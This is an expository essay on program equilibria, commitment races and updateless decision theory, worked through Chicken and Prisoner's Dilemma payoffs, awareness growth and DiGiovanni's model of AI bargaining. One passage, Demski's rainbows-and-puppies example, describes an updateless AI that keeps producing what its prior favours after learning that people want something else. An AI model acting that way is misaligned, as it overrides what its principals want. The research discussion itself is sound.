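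Simulation becomes harder with more players. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. When e is below 1/2, that average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call the result a "hydra".

### Many equilibria

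Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem about what conditional commitments can achieve, which they call a commitment folk theorem because it parallels the folk theorem for repeated games. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, played once, there is a set of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every pair of average payoffs that is both feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if some lottery over the game's outcomes would produce it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the other player tried to minimize her payoff.

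The theorem assumes that each device can respond to the other and that both players know the payoffs. Either player can decline to commit and choose an ordinary action instead, which the other's device cannot observe. The result extends to more players if those who punish a deviation can coordinate their punishments. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends it to players with private information, provided they have no incentive to misreport what they know.

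The proof needs a lottery that neither player can rig. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a custody dispute over one child. Each parent seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, and they sign a contract that gives custody to one parent if the numbers match and to the other if they don't. Either parent can guarantee an even chance of custody by choosing a number at random, whatever the other writes.

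In the general construction, each player submits a target (a lottery over outcomes), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the targets are the same, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the remainder to draw an outcome from the lottery. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other picks a number at random. If the targets differ, both fallback actions take effect. In equilibrium, each player's fallback holds the other's payoff as low as possible, so neither can gain by naming a different target.

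The equilibria can be very unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player can secure 1 by defecting, so any feasible pair of payoffs that gives both at least 1 can occur in equilibrium. On AXRP, Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, they get 1.8 and 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would always defect against any other program, leaving the first with at most 1. The second player could cooperate as little as a third of the time, which would give them 1 and about 4.3. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and in Chicken the theorem allows either driver to win every time.

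So the theorem establishes which outcomes conditional commitments can sustain, but it doesn't give the players a way to choose among them. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts. The buyer and seller can each sign any contract, but the sale goes through only if they sign the same one. They think a match is fairly likely if the two can talk first and hard to imagine if they can't. Talking helps most when the parties don't mind much which contract they sign. If they prefer different prices, each may sign a contract that favours them and they may lose the sale, like Schelling's letter-writers. In the general construction, they would also trigger both punishments.

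### Choosing a program and choosing an action

Critch argues that FairBot poses a problem for causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither output can affect the other, so on causal grounds each FairBot seems to do better by printing "defect". But a FairBot cannot print "defect" while its opponent prints "cooperate", because the opponent cooperates only if it has proved that the FairBot will cooperate too.

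The difficulty disappears if the person who submits the program makes the decision. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes this as the viewpoint of "principals", real or hypothetical, who design policies for others to carry out.

Alice's program reads Bob's before it acts, so Bob's choice of program has an ordinary causal effect on what Alice's program does. A causal decision theorist who expects to face FairBot will therefore submit a program that cooperates. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the same point against the view that this kind of cooperation needs a non-causal theory. A causal agent defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma when it can only choose to cooperate or defect, but not when it can submit a conditional commitment that the other side will read.

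An updateless agent can follow the same if-then plan without submitting a program. For example, its policy might be to cooperate with another agent if and only if it can prove that the other agent will cooperate with it. A causal agent needs a device that binds it to the plan, and the device must be in place before the other side's program reads the causal agent's program.

The updateless agent has a different problem, which is convincing others that it will follow its policy. If Bob can read the program Alice has submitted, and the rules of the game guarantee that it will act for her, he has no reason to doubt her commitment. A disposition is harder to inspect. If Bob can't tell whether Alice is updateless, her policy gives him no more reason to cooperate than an empty promise would. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* treats it as a big assumption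 that an agent can both act updatelessly at the critical moment and make this credible to others.

The philosopher David Gauthier had already described a disposition to cooperate conditionally in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "constrained maximisers" cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with people they expect to cooperate in return, and defect against the rest. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become such a person if people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly. The less translucent people are, the more often constrained maximisers fail to cooperate with each other or are exploited by defectors they have misjudged. When two constrained maximisers meet, each will cooperate if the other will, which is consistent with both cooperating and with both defecting. The proof-based programs later had to avoid the same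 circularity.

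## Commitments that leave out contingencies, and how they can be repaired

Alice's best policy against a predictor that responds to her policy is to always dare. Macé and colleagues add a second type of predictor, which dares regardless of her policy. They call this type "crazy" and the original type "normal".

A crazy predictor may be rational. It may have wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve, it may prefer crashing to yielding, or it may be an ordinary driver who threw out the steering wheel before learning anything about her.

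### A clause for the crazy predictor

Alice can avoid crashing into a crazy predictor by adding an exception to her policy of daring, so that she swerves if the predictor dares. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. When she sees the predictor dare, she cannot tell whether it is crazy.

| Alice's reply to a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
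|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better if p is above 1/10. If p is 3%, she loses only 0.3 on average by always daring, so she should leave the clause out. If p is 20%, she loses 2 on average, so she should include it.

The clause prevents the crash, but she no longer wins against normal predictors, because they foresee that she will swerve and therefore dare. A clause that applied only to crazy predictors would be much better, with an average of −p. A program that reads its opponent's code might be able to apply such a clause, but a normal predictor would then gain by making itself crazy before the program read its code.

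Alice could also randomise. Suppose she swerves in reply to 89% of dares, and the predictor can foresee these odds but not her reply to a particular dare. A normal predictor then expects −1.1 from daring and −1 from swerving, so it still swerves. Against a crazy predictor, Alice gets −1.99 on average instead of −10. This policy beats always swerving in reply to a dare as long as p is below about one half. The threshold of 1/10 therefore applies only if she must always give the same reply.

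### Deciding late as if one had committed early

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* examines an argument that an updateless Alice doesn't have to work all this out before she starts driving, because she can later do what a wiser version of her past self would have wanted to commit to.

Suppose Alice has made no plans when a predictor dares. She asks which kinds of predictor she might have met and how common each kind is, setting aside what this one has just done. She then compares the policies she could have adopted and carries out the best one. If she puts p at 20%, she swerves, just as she would have with a well-drafted commitment. She has had until now to learn about predictors, and she only needs to work out her reply to the situation she is actually in.

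This procedure doesn't always avoid a crash. If Alice puts p at 3%, her best fixed policy is to dare. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so she can infer that the one in front of her is crazy. An updateful driver would then swerve, but Alice still dares and crashes. She accepts the crash because the same policy wins against the other 97% of predictors.

DiGiovanni sets two conditions for deciding late: the agent must be able to act updatelessly when the moment comes, and others must believe that it will.

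To meet the first, Alice must resist the psychological pull of updateful choice. DiGiovanni expects this pull to be strong because updateful choice works well in the vast majority of decisions, though perhaps weaker in AI systems than in people. Alice must also work out afterwards which policy was best beforehand, which requires deciding how much her wiser past self would have known. If that imagined self knows that this predictor has dared, it will recommend swerving, and anyone can bully Alice. If it knows too little, it will recommend commitments that look foolish in hindsight.

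A sensible compromise would be to let the imagined self know anything that others could not have used to influence Alice. The share of crazy predictors on the road seems to qualify. But if some drivers have been daring in order to build a record of stubbornness, Alice rewards them by relying on that record.

The second condition is credibility. Others may not believe that Alice will follow her policy, because updateful choice is the natural default and unusual behaviour is hard to make credible. How confident they must be depends on the payoffs. An opponent who thinks she will dare in reply with probability b expects −10b from daring and −1 from swerving, so a probability above 10% is enough to deter it. If the payoff from a crash were only −2, the probability would have to be above 50%. If Alice's credibility is below the threshold, she still has a reason to throw out her steering wheel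 early and in public.

If both conditions hold, deciding late can prevent some conflicts. In DiGiovanni's example, two parties are heading for conflict only because one of them never considered another impartial way of dividing the gains. If that party decides late, it can consider the alternative then.

### Possibilities the agent had never conceived of

So far, Alice has known that crazy predictors exist. If the idea has never occurred to her, she has no probability for it at all. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, she rules out the possibilities that her evidence contradicts and scales up the rest in proportion. This doesn't help her, because if she was certain that every predictor is normal, she stays certain.

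She could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which might make her more cautious about committing. But this would not determine what she should do once she thought of a particular new possibility. Thinking of a new possibility is called awareness growth, and Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways an updateless agent can respond to it.

- A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan.
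- An open-minded agent sets a new prior, the one it now thinks it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. From then on it follows the best policy by that prior, choosing among policies that fit what it has already done.

An agent cannot always be closed-minded. It may discover a rule that forbids the action it had planned, and then its plan gives it no guidance. It could follow the nearest permitted plan, or be open-minded only in such cases.

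Open-mindedness differs from ordinary updating because the agent doesn't treat what it has seen as evidence about which situation it is in. When an open-minded Alice sees a dare and thinks of crazy predictors for the first time, she estimates how probable they were before the game began and doesn't adjust that estimate in light of the dare.

### When the other side makes Alice think of it

Macé and colleagues work through a game in which Alice at first knows only of normal predictors. They assume for simplicity that seeing a dare makes her think of crazy ones, though a surprised driver might instead doubt what she had seen.

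An agent's history in this game includes what she is aware of as well as what she has seen, so Alice's policy has to cover three histories:

1. She has seen the predictor swerve and knows only of normal predictors.
2. She has seen it dare and still knows only of normal predictors.
3. She has seen it dare and knows of both types.

The second history never occurs, because a dare always makes Alice think of the crazy type. It belongs in the model because Alice expects a dare to look like this before she has seen one.

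She plans to dare in the first two histories. If she would also dare in the third, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves, so she never thinks of crazy predictors. If she would swerve in the third, a normal predictor dares because this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve.

Suppose that when Alice thinks of the crazy type, she gives each type a prior probability of one half. In the third history, daring is then worth −5 on average, and swerving is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves, which a normal predictor can exploit. She gets −1 against it, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

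Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by increasing the agent's awareness, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have under its old policy. They define two kinds of open-minded agent. The first always follows the policy that is best ex ante by its new prior. The second does the same unless this would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

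No agent can always have both properties. With even odds, the only policy that protects Alice from normal predictors is to dare in all three histories, and her own new prior values that at −5. The conflict arises whenever changing her mind costs her something against the adversary that prompted the change but is still best on average over everyone she might have met. (If she can randomise as before, the conflict arises only when she thinks crazy predictors are at least about as common as normal ones.)

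Macé and colleagues prefer the policy that is best ex ante. If Alice endorses her new prior, she cannot consistently reject the policy it recommends just because one type of opponent benefits. Their argument is convincing within its scope. Open-mindedness makes Alice no easier to exploit than full awareness would have, because an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start, and had thought them equally common, would also have swerved, and normal predictors would have exploited her too.

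A critic can still object that if Alice revises her policy when someone behaves in a way she had never imagined, others have a reason to behave in such ways as early and as visibly as possible. Open-mindedness limits this, because an adversary's behavior can draw Alice's attention to a possibility without making it more probable in her new prior. If she thinks of crazy predictors and decides that only 3% of predictors were likely to be crazy, she dares and the adversary's trick fails.

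That limit depends on separating awareness from evidence, which can be difficult. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a paper on how beliefs should change when awareness grows, points out that the existence of a possibility may itself be informative. In one of its cases, an agent changes its view of whether another agent is rational just by becoming aware of something new. Alice might likewise think that if crazy driving happens at all, it is probably not very rare.

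Economists have studied a similar kind of manipulation. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a principal deals with an agent whose costs she doesn't know. In one example, she has thought of costs of 0.99 and 1.99 but not of 2.99. The agent can make her aware of the third figure or leave her unaware of it. This model and the Chicken example both represent a game as several trees, one for each level of awareness, and a player can move from a smaller tree to a larger one during play.

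### Setting the new prior

Whether Alice swerves in the third history depends on the probability she gives to the crazy type once she has thought of it. The best-known rule for revising probabilities when awareness grows is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. If you think a film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and then realise it could be a drama when you had only considered comedies and thrillers, you should still think German twice as likely as French.

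The rule doesn't specify how much probability the new possibility should get. Alice began by considering only normal predictors, so she obeys the rule whether she now gives the crazy type 3% or 50%, but she dares at 3% and swerves at 50%.

Many philosophers also doubt that the rule is right. *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses a counterexample by Anna Mahtani. You are staying in a flat with your friend Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so you give "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" a probability of one half each. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the ratio between those two probabilities must stay the same, they remain equal, which leaves no probability that the other tenant is the singer.

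One could restrict the rule to possibilities that exclude each other, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to that version too. In it, you think Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. Since you know nothing about how common any of these views are, you might reasonably give each of the four views a probability of a quarter. "Liberal" is then twice as probable as "conservative", although the two were equally probable before.

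Becoming aware of a new possibility can also change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson give an example in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. You see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely to you, relative to their just being warm friends. A defender of the rule could split this into two steps, in which your awareness first grows without changing the ratio and your beliefs then change separately. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as ad hoc, because nothing seems to prompt the second step.

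There is no agreed replacement. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that her cases show that we must settle how the set of possibilities changes before asking how to spread probability over it. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism against the widespread view that it can handle awareness growth only with defective catch-all propositions.

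Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence. He thinks that you are usually no longer bound by your old probabilities when you realise you would have set them differently had you been aware of more from the start. You may then choose a new prior over the larger set of possibilities and update it on all your evidence. An open-minded updateless agent can choose the new prior but can't update it on its evidence.

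If Pettigrew is right, two equally reasonable versions of Alice could think of the crazy type at the same moment and still choose opposite actions. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of prior open, but they favour using principles that assign a prior to any set of possibilities, and revising those principles on reflection. They use the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability, only as an unrealistic illustration. In Chicken, its probabilities depend on how Alice divides up the possibilities. If she lists mistaken, spiteful and already committed predictors separately, the crazy types together get a probability of three quarters instead of one half. A more realistic Alice would consider what sort of process produces predictors and how often it would produce crazy ones.

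### Learning which prior to use

Macé and colleagues focus mainly on priors that leave something out. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that a prior can also cause trouble by including too much.

Suppose your prior gives some weight to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward you for having an updateful policy, but you live on Earth, where Omega offers the counterfactual mugging. If you are updateful, you soon learn that there are no lizards here and ignore them, but if you are updateless, you still judge policies by the prior, so no amount of evidence removes their influence. Suppose Omega's policy is to take $100 from you if a fair coin lands one way and give you $1,000 if it lands the other, provided you would pay. With a 1% prior probability of Lizard World, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $450, or about $446, so a lizard reward of more than about $44,600 is enough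 to make you refuse. Agents need broad priors in order to learn, but a broad prior is likely to contain many such worlds.

Demski's other example is a mugging in which Omega comes back every week and cites the same coin toss. You pay $100 each time, and you would have received $10,000 each time if the coin had landed the other way. Every payment is as good a bet as the first under the prior, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, although some commenters were happy to keep paying.

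One remedy is a rule that Demski calls Eventual Learning. The agent follows the policy that is best by the beliefs it held some time ago, and the date of those beliefs keeps moving forward, so it might always use its beliefs from a year earlier. Such an agent would pay Omega for a year and then stop, and it would eventually stop caring about lizards too. It could still pay when Omega tossed a new coin. Demski doesn't endorse the rule as a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show that an agent following UDT can refuse to learn.

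Such a rule would have a drawback in a commitment race. If Alice eventually updates on Bob's commitment, Bob only has to hold out until she does. The delay protects her in a single encounter on the road but not in a dispute that lasts for years.

Demski also gives an argument for learning which prior is correct. Imagine we could build an updateless AI with exactly the right goals and only had to choose its prior. We would want it to use ours, but we don't know precisely what ours is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates and the AI could find out which is right. If acting on a mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct one, we would want the AI to update on what it finds. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we should endorse.

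A commenter objected that ordinary UDT can handle this, since its policy can depend on what the agent finds out. Demski accepts that it sometimes can. Suppose an AI thinks we are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Making rainbows is worth 100 if we value them, making puppies is worth 90 if we value those, and making the wrong thing is worth nothing. A policy of finding out which we value and making that averages 95, while always making rainbows averages 50.

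The trouble comes from what Demski calls "nosy neighbors", which are hypotheses under which our values also cover what happens in other possible worlds. Suppose that if we value rainbows, we value them just as much in the world where we turn out to prefer puppies, and the same goes for puppies. Always making rainbows now scores 200 if we value rainbows and nothing if we value puppies, an average of 100. Finding out first which we value still averages 95. The updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that we want puppies.

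Another commenter doubted that anyone can tell in general which updates are safe, because somebody might punish an agent for learning which prior it endorses, just as for learning anything else. Demski is willing to assume that this won't happen to get clean theoretical results, and hopes that an agent can capture some of the gains from being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one world. In a commitment race, though, an agent has to worry about exactly those people who gain by influencing what it learns.

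### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An agent that can rewrite itself might not stay open-minded, just as an updateful agent might not stay updateful. In 2024 Demski knew of no proof that UDT itself is stable in this way. A decision procedure "tiles" if agents that use it choose to keep it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic tiling results for several versions of UDT, under certain conditions.

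In the case of awareness growth, an agent that trusts its later judgement has no general reason to close its mind. If Alice expects to set a sensible prior when something new occurs to her, she should want to act on it. Macé and colleagues think that she would commit to ignoring new possibilities only if at least one of three things were true:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- She believes that it could lead her to beliefs or preferences that she doesn't now endorse.
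- Others treat her differently because she is open-minded.

Alice can't easily judge whether the second is true. Pettigrew notes that you can expect in general to become aware of new possibilities, but you can't consider a particular one without already being aware of it. Some economic models do include beliefs about becoming aware. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), an agent samples objects one at a time and has beliefs about whether the next will be of a kind it has never seen. With such beliefs, Alice could estimate how often she would be surprised, but not whether a surprise would make her wiser or merely easier to pressure.

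The third is the most important in a commitment race, because it gives agents a reason to make crude commitments, which are more credible. Bob can easily simulate a driver who always dares, but to predict an open-minded Alice, he has to work out what she might think of and what prior she would then set. If Bob yields only to policies he can predict, Alice gains by refusing to consider new possibilities, and she has to commit to this before she knows what they are.

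## Why two updateless agents can still make incompatible demands

So far, the updateless Alice has faced predictors, and always daring was her best policy against those that adapt to it. Now suppose that Bob is updateless too, and that neither of them has overlooked any kind of opponent. Bob has the same reason to want a policy that Alice will adapt to, but they can't both get the other to adapt.

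In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that such a pair can still crash. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent loses bargaining power if its demand depends on what the other side demands.
2. An updateless agent can avoid this by choosing a policy that ignores the other side's demand.
3. If both agents do so, they are in effect playing simultaneous Chicken, in which each driver acts without knowing what the other will do. Each then dares if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve.
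4. Nothing guarantees that their priors will lead them to compatible choices.

A crash remains possible, but DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because aggressive demands are riskier than fair ones.

### When it pays not to look

"Bargaining power" is a vague term, and DiGiovanni later called the 2023 argument imprecise. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni's 2026 follow-up, explains the first premise step by step. Alice has registered her program on a server that both sides trust, and Bob can read it before he commits to his own. Reading it would let him avoid conflict. But suppose Alice's program can detect whether he has read it. If he has, he probably meant to adapt to whatever he found, so Alice does better if her program demands more in that case. Bob can foresee this, so he must choose between reading the program, which removes the risk of conflict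 but makes a bad deal more likely, and committing without reading it.

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 4% chance that Alice's program dares against someone who hasn't looked at it. With the Chicken payoffs, daring without looking gives him −0.4 on average. If he looks and her program's choice doesn't depend on that, he can do the opposite of whatever it does, which gives him −0.04 on average. If her program always dares against people who have looked, he gets −1. He should therefore look unless he thinks there is more than a 3/8 chance that her program always dares against people who have looked.

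So the first premise doesn't always hold. Adapting hurts Bob only if Alice can detect or foresee it and is likely enough to take advantage of it. She may not need a sophisticated program to do this. DiGiovanni notes that she could watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as Bob has visited it.

### Ignoring the other side's demand

An updateless Bob could read Alice's program and then act as if he hadn't, but Alice may be unable to tell whether he adapted his choice to it. If her program dares against everyone who has read it, and Bob reads it and still dares, they crash. He therefore has a reason to stay away from the server unless he can show that reading her program didn't affect his choice. In this exceptional case, information can harm even an updateless agent.

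An updateless agent uses its prior to decide whether responding to a fact is worth the risk of being exploited. As *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out, agents with different priors may therefore respond to different facts and fail to coordinate.

Other agents can still influence an open-minded agent by making it aware of new possibilities. In a comment on the post by Macé and colleagues, Kokotajlo argues that if all the agents are updateless in this way, each has a reason to hurry to surprise the others, which recreates the commitment races problem.

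Macé and colleagues again reply that full awareness would have left the agents just as exploitable. Kokotajlo objects that anyone who gives in to threats could say something similar, since they too would have wanted to give in if they had known the threat was coming. The cases differ because Macé and colleagues mean an agent that knew such opponents were possible, not one that knew it would meet one. But although they defend the agent's choice, the other side still has a reason to commit quickly, so if the second premise is partly false, the race continues for that reason instead.

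Suppose Alice and Bob both ignore each other's demands, so that each policy is a single action. As before, daring is better if the chance that the other driver dares is below 1/19. If Alice and Bob each put that chance at 4%, daring is worth −0.4 on average and swerving is worth −0.52. Both dare, and both get −10.

Neither agent has misapplied UDT or forgotten a contingency. Each assigned a 4% probability to the other daring. They may even see the crash coming, but both have already rejected the policy of swerving when the other dares, because an opponent could exploit it.

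Small differences in belief can change the result. If Alice and Bob both put the chance at 6%, daring is worth −0.6 and swerving −0.53, so both swerve. If Alice puts it at 4% and Bob still puts it at 6%, she dares and he swerves.

### What each side knows when it commits

Two agents can be playing simultaneous Chicken even if they commit on different days, because the order of moves depends on what each has learned, not on when each commits. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) models two AI agents without assuming that they commit at the same time. They bargain over a resource after a time T, the first moment when each knows which single program the other has committed to. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If not, each carries out a fallback, such as leaving the resource alone or fighting.

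In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if Bob's program disagrees. If Bob's program insists on 70%, the two programs fight.

Before T, each agent can do three things:

- It can commit to restrictions on the program it will use.
- It can open or close channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments.
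- It can prepare, for instance by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

An agent can commit to part of a program and leave the rest until it knows more. It might first rule out accepting less than half, for example, or delegate its later decisions to a successor. DiGiovanni also counts a resolution to follow UDT as a commitment, so an agent that adopts UDT early has already made one, using whatever prior it had at the time.

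By time T, each side knows the other's program but can no longer replace its own. The outcome depends on how much each side knew when it gave up its last chance to adapt.

DiGiovanni gives a reason why an agent might close its channel. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet make it credible. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but he would only want to if he expected this to influence her. She can show him that it won't by closing her channel until her program is ready. But Bob may do the same, and then neither learns of the other's commitment in time.

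The model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information. It also leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. DiGiovanni doesn't expect the first two simplifications to change which remedies look most promising. Reputation could matter more, since a record of never giving way may persuade future partners to yield, though the crashes it leads to may put them off.

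### Choosing a program without knowing the other's

Conditional commitments seem to offer a way to avoid incompatible demands, because a program that reads its opponent doesn't have to guess what the opponent will do. Suppose Alice and Bob can each submit one of three programs. Always Dare and Always Swerve ignore the opponent. Firm swerves against any program that swerves against it and dares against all others.

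*An Essay on Bargaining* already contains the idea that a threat requires a firm commitment, and *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) quotes Schelling's remark that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

When Firm meets Firm, each program's action depends on the other's. Suppose they resolve this as FairBot does, by searching for a proof that the other will swerve. Both find one, so both swerve. The table gives the payoffs, with Alice's first.

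| | Bob: Always Swerve | Bob: Firm | Bob: Always Dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Always Swerve** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice: Firm** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −10, −10 |
| **Alice: Always Dare** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Firm against Firm is an equilibrium, because Alice would still get −0.5 if she switched to Always Swerve and would crash if she switched to Always Dare. This improves on ordinary Chicken, where mutual swerving isn't an equilibrium. But Always Dare against Always Swerve is an equilibrium too, whichever driver dares. We would expect both the peaceful and the lopsided equilibria from the commitment folk theorem.

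Alice and Bob therefore have the same problem choosing programs as they had choosing actions, because each must choose without knowing the other's choice.

Against Always Dare, Firm scores nine points less than Always Swerve, and against Bob's other two programs it scores the same. So if Alice thinks that Bob's choice won't respond to hers, and gives Always Dare any probability, she should prefer Always Swerve to Firm. If both drivers discard Firm for this reason, the four remaining cells are the original game of Chicken.

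Alice can still have reason to submit Always Dare. Let f be the probability she assigns to Bob submitting Firm, and d the probability she assigns to him submitting Always Dare. Always Dare is her best program if 10f + 9.5d is below 0.5. If she is 96% sure that Bob will submit Always Swerve, this holds however she divides the other 4%. Two drivers who are both that confident submit Always Dare and crash, although either could have prevented the crash by submitting a different program.

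Firmness helps Alice only if Bob's choice depends on it. Suppose Bob sees Alice's program before he picks his own. If she submits Always Swerve, he picks Always Dare and she gets −1. If she submits Firm, he swerves and she gets −0.5. If she submits Always Dare, he also swerves, and she gets 0. So if Alice is certain that Bob will respond this way, she does better to submit Always Dare than Firm.

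Firm can be the best choice for Alice if her beliefs are more mixed. She must think that Bob may well respond to her program, that he is quite likely to have submitted Firm himself if he doesn't, and that he is very unlikely to have submitted Always Dare.

Bob could submit a more accommodating program that works out Bob's preferred demand, checks whether it conflicts with Alice's, and demands less if it does. In Chicken, such a program would dare unless that caused a crash, which gets the best available result against both Always Swerve and Always Dare. But DiGiovanni points out that Alice then has an incentive to demand more from any program that lowers its demand in this way, so Bob may prefer to risk submitting one that doesn't.

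### Choosing as if the other side will adapt

Alice can believe that Bob will foresee what she does without believing that he would adapt to anything she might do. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) drew this distinction in reply to McClennen, the defender of resolute choice. Game theorists often assume that a rational player expects a rational opponent to have foreseen her choice. McClennen argued that this assumption would justify an absurd rule, under which everyone chooses as if they were moving first and the other player were watching. Gibbard agreed that the rule is absurd, since it makes both drivers in Chicken drive straight and crash, but denied that it follows from the assumption.

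He compared the mistake to wishful thinking about arithmetic. Suppose you have won prizes of $58 and $67, but can collect them only if you mark the correct total on a multiple-choice test with options from $110 to $130. You are slow at sums but always get them right. So if you are going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But you would be foolish to mark $130 because you would rather have $130 than $125.

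Similarly, Alice may be sure that if daring is the rational choice, Bob has worked this out and will swerve. That doesn't mean he would swerve if she dared, because daring may not be the rational choice, in which case he expects her to do something else.

Gibbard set out two requirements that a strategy X might have to meet:

- **The sound requirement:** X does at least as well against the best reply to X as any alternative does against that same reply.
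- **The faulty requirement:** X does at least as well against the best reply to X as any alternative does against the best reply to that alternative.

In Chicken, daring and swerving both meet the sound requirement because each is the best reply to the other. Against a driver who swerves, daring gets 0 and swerving gets −0.5. Against a driver who dares, swerving gets −1 and daring gets −10. The sound requirement therefore doesn't settle which Alice should choose. The faulty requirement favors daring, because it compares the 0 from daring with the −1 from swerving. The same comparison applies to Bob, so both dare and they crash.

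The faulty comparison gives 0 for Always Dare, −0.5 for Firm and −1 for Always Swerve. Anyone who recommends Firm because the other side will adjust to it is relying on this comparison, which favours Always Dare even more.

The faulty requirement leads to good decisions when the opponent responds to every policy. A normal predictor does this, so the updateless Alice was right to dare against one. She would be wrong to treat another updateless agent the same way when it is trying not to respond to her.

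A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* applies this reasoning to a program like Always Dare. If Bob would yield to such a program, Alice wants to become one, and vice versa, so neither wants to be an agent that yields to it. But an agent that dares against Always Dare is more or less an Always Dare program itself, and two such agents crash into each other.

### Why the two priors may not fit together

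DiGiovanni's fourth premise is that two updateless agents aren't guaranteed to have identical priors. But identical estimates wouldn't be enough to prevent a crash. Alice and Bob each put the chance that the other would dare at 4%, and they still crashed. They need compatible priors. For example, if both believed that Alice would dare and Bob would swerve, each would do as the other expected.

A game theorist might object that the two estimates of 4% were badly wrong. If every driver reasoned like Alice and Bob, every driver would dare. Their choices don't form a Nash equilibrium, so perhaps rational agents would not hold such beliefs.

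DiGiovanni replies that agents would have to learn a lot about each other before we could expect an equilibrium, and that each has a reason not to learn it before committing. Alice could study Bob's past behaviour, but he has presumably revised his beliefs about other agents since then, and there may have been much less at stake in those decisions.

Alice could instead try to work out what a rational Bob would do. The economist David Pearce, whom DiGiovanni quotes, objected in 1984 that this assumes Bob has only one rational choice. Gibbard raised a similar possibility, that the correct theory of rationality permits several choices. Bob could then know that theory, and know that Alice is rational, without knowing what she will do. This seems to be true in Chicken, where both actions meet the sound requirement.

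*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) formally models such uncertainty by letting players have inaccurate beliefs about each other's programs. Earlier work on program games had concentrated on Nash equilibria. The paper also discusses a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about players who can talk before a game. In a bargaining problem, each player is guaranteed a certain minimum payoff if they know each other's strategies exactly, apart from any randomising, but not if their beliefs may be wrong.

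More intelligence might not make the agents' demands compatible. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, even arbitrarily capable agents might have different priors, or different ways of reasoning when they can't compute everything. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the post's author points out that getting better at the board game Go makes it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of oneself. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, because cleverer agents can find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to get a larger share. The improvement in cooperation could still outweigh the improvement in competing for a share, but that needs a separate argument.

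### Agents who reason alike

Alice and Bob might still avoid a crash if they reason in similar enough ways. If they follow exactly the same procedure in the same situation, Bob makes the same decision as Alice. She can therefore treat daring as choosing a crash, since Bob would dare too.

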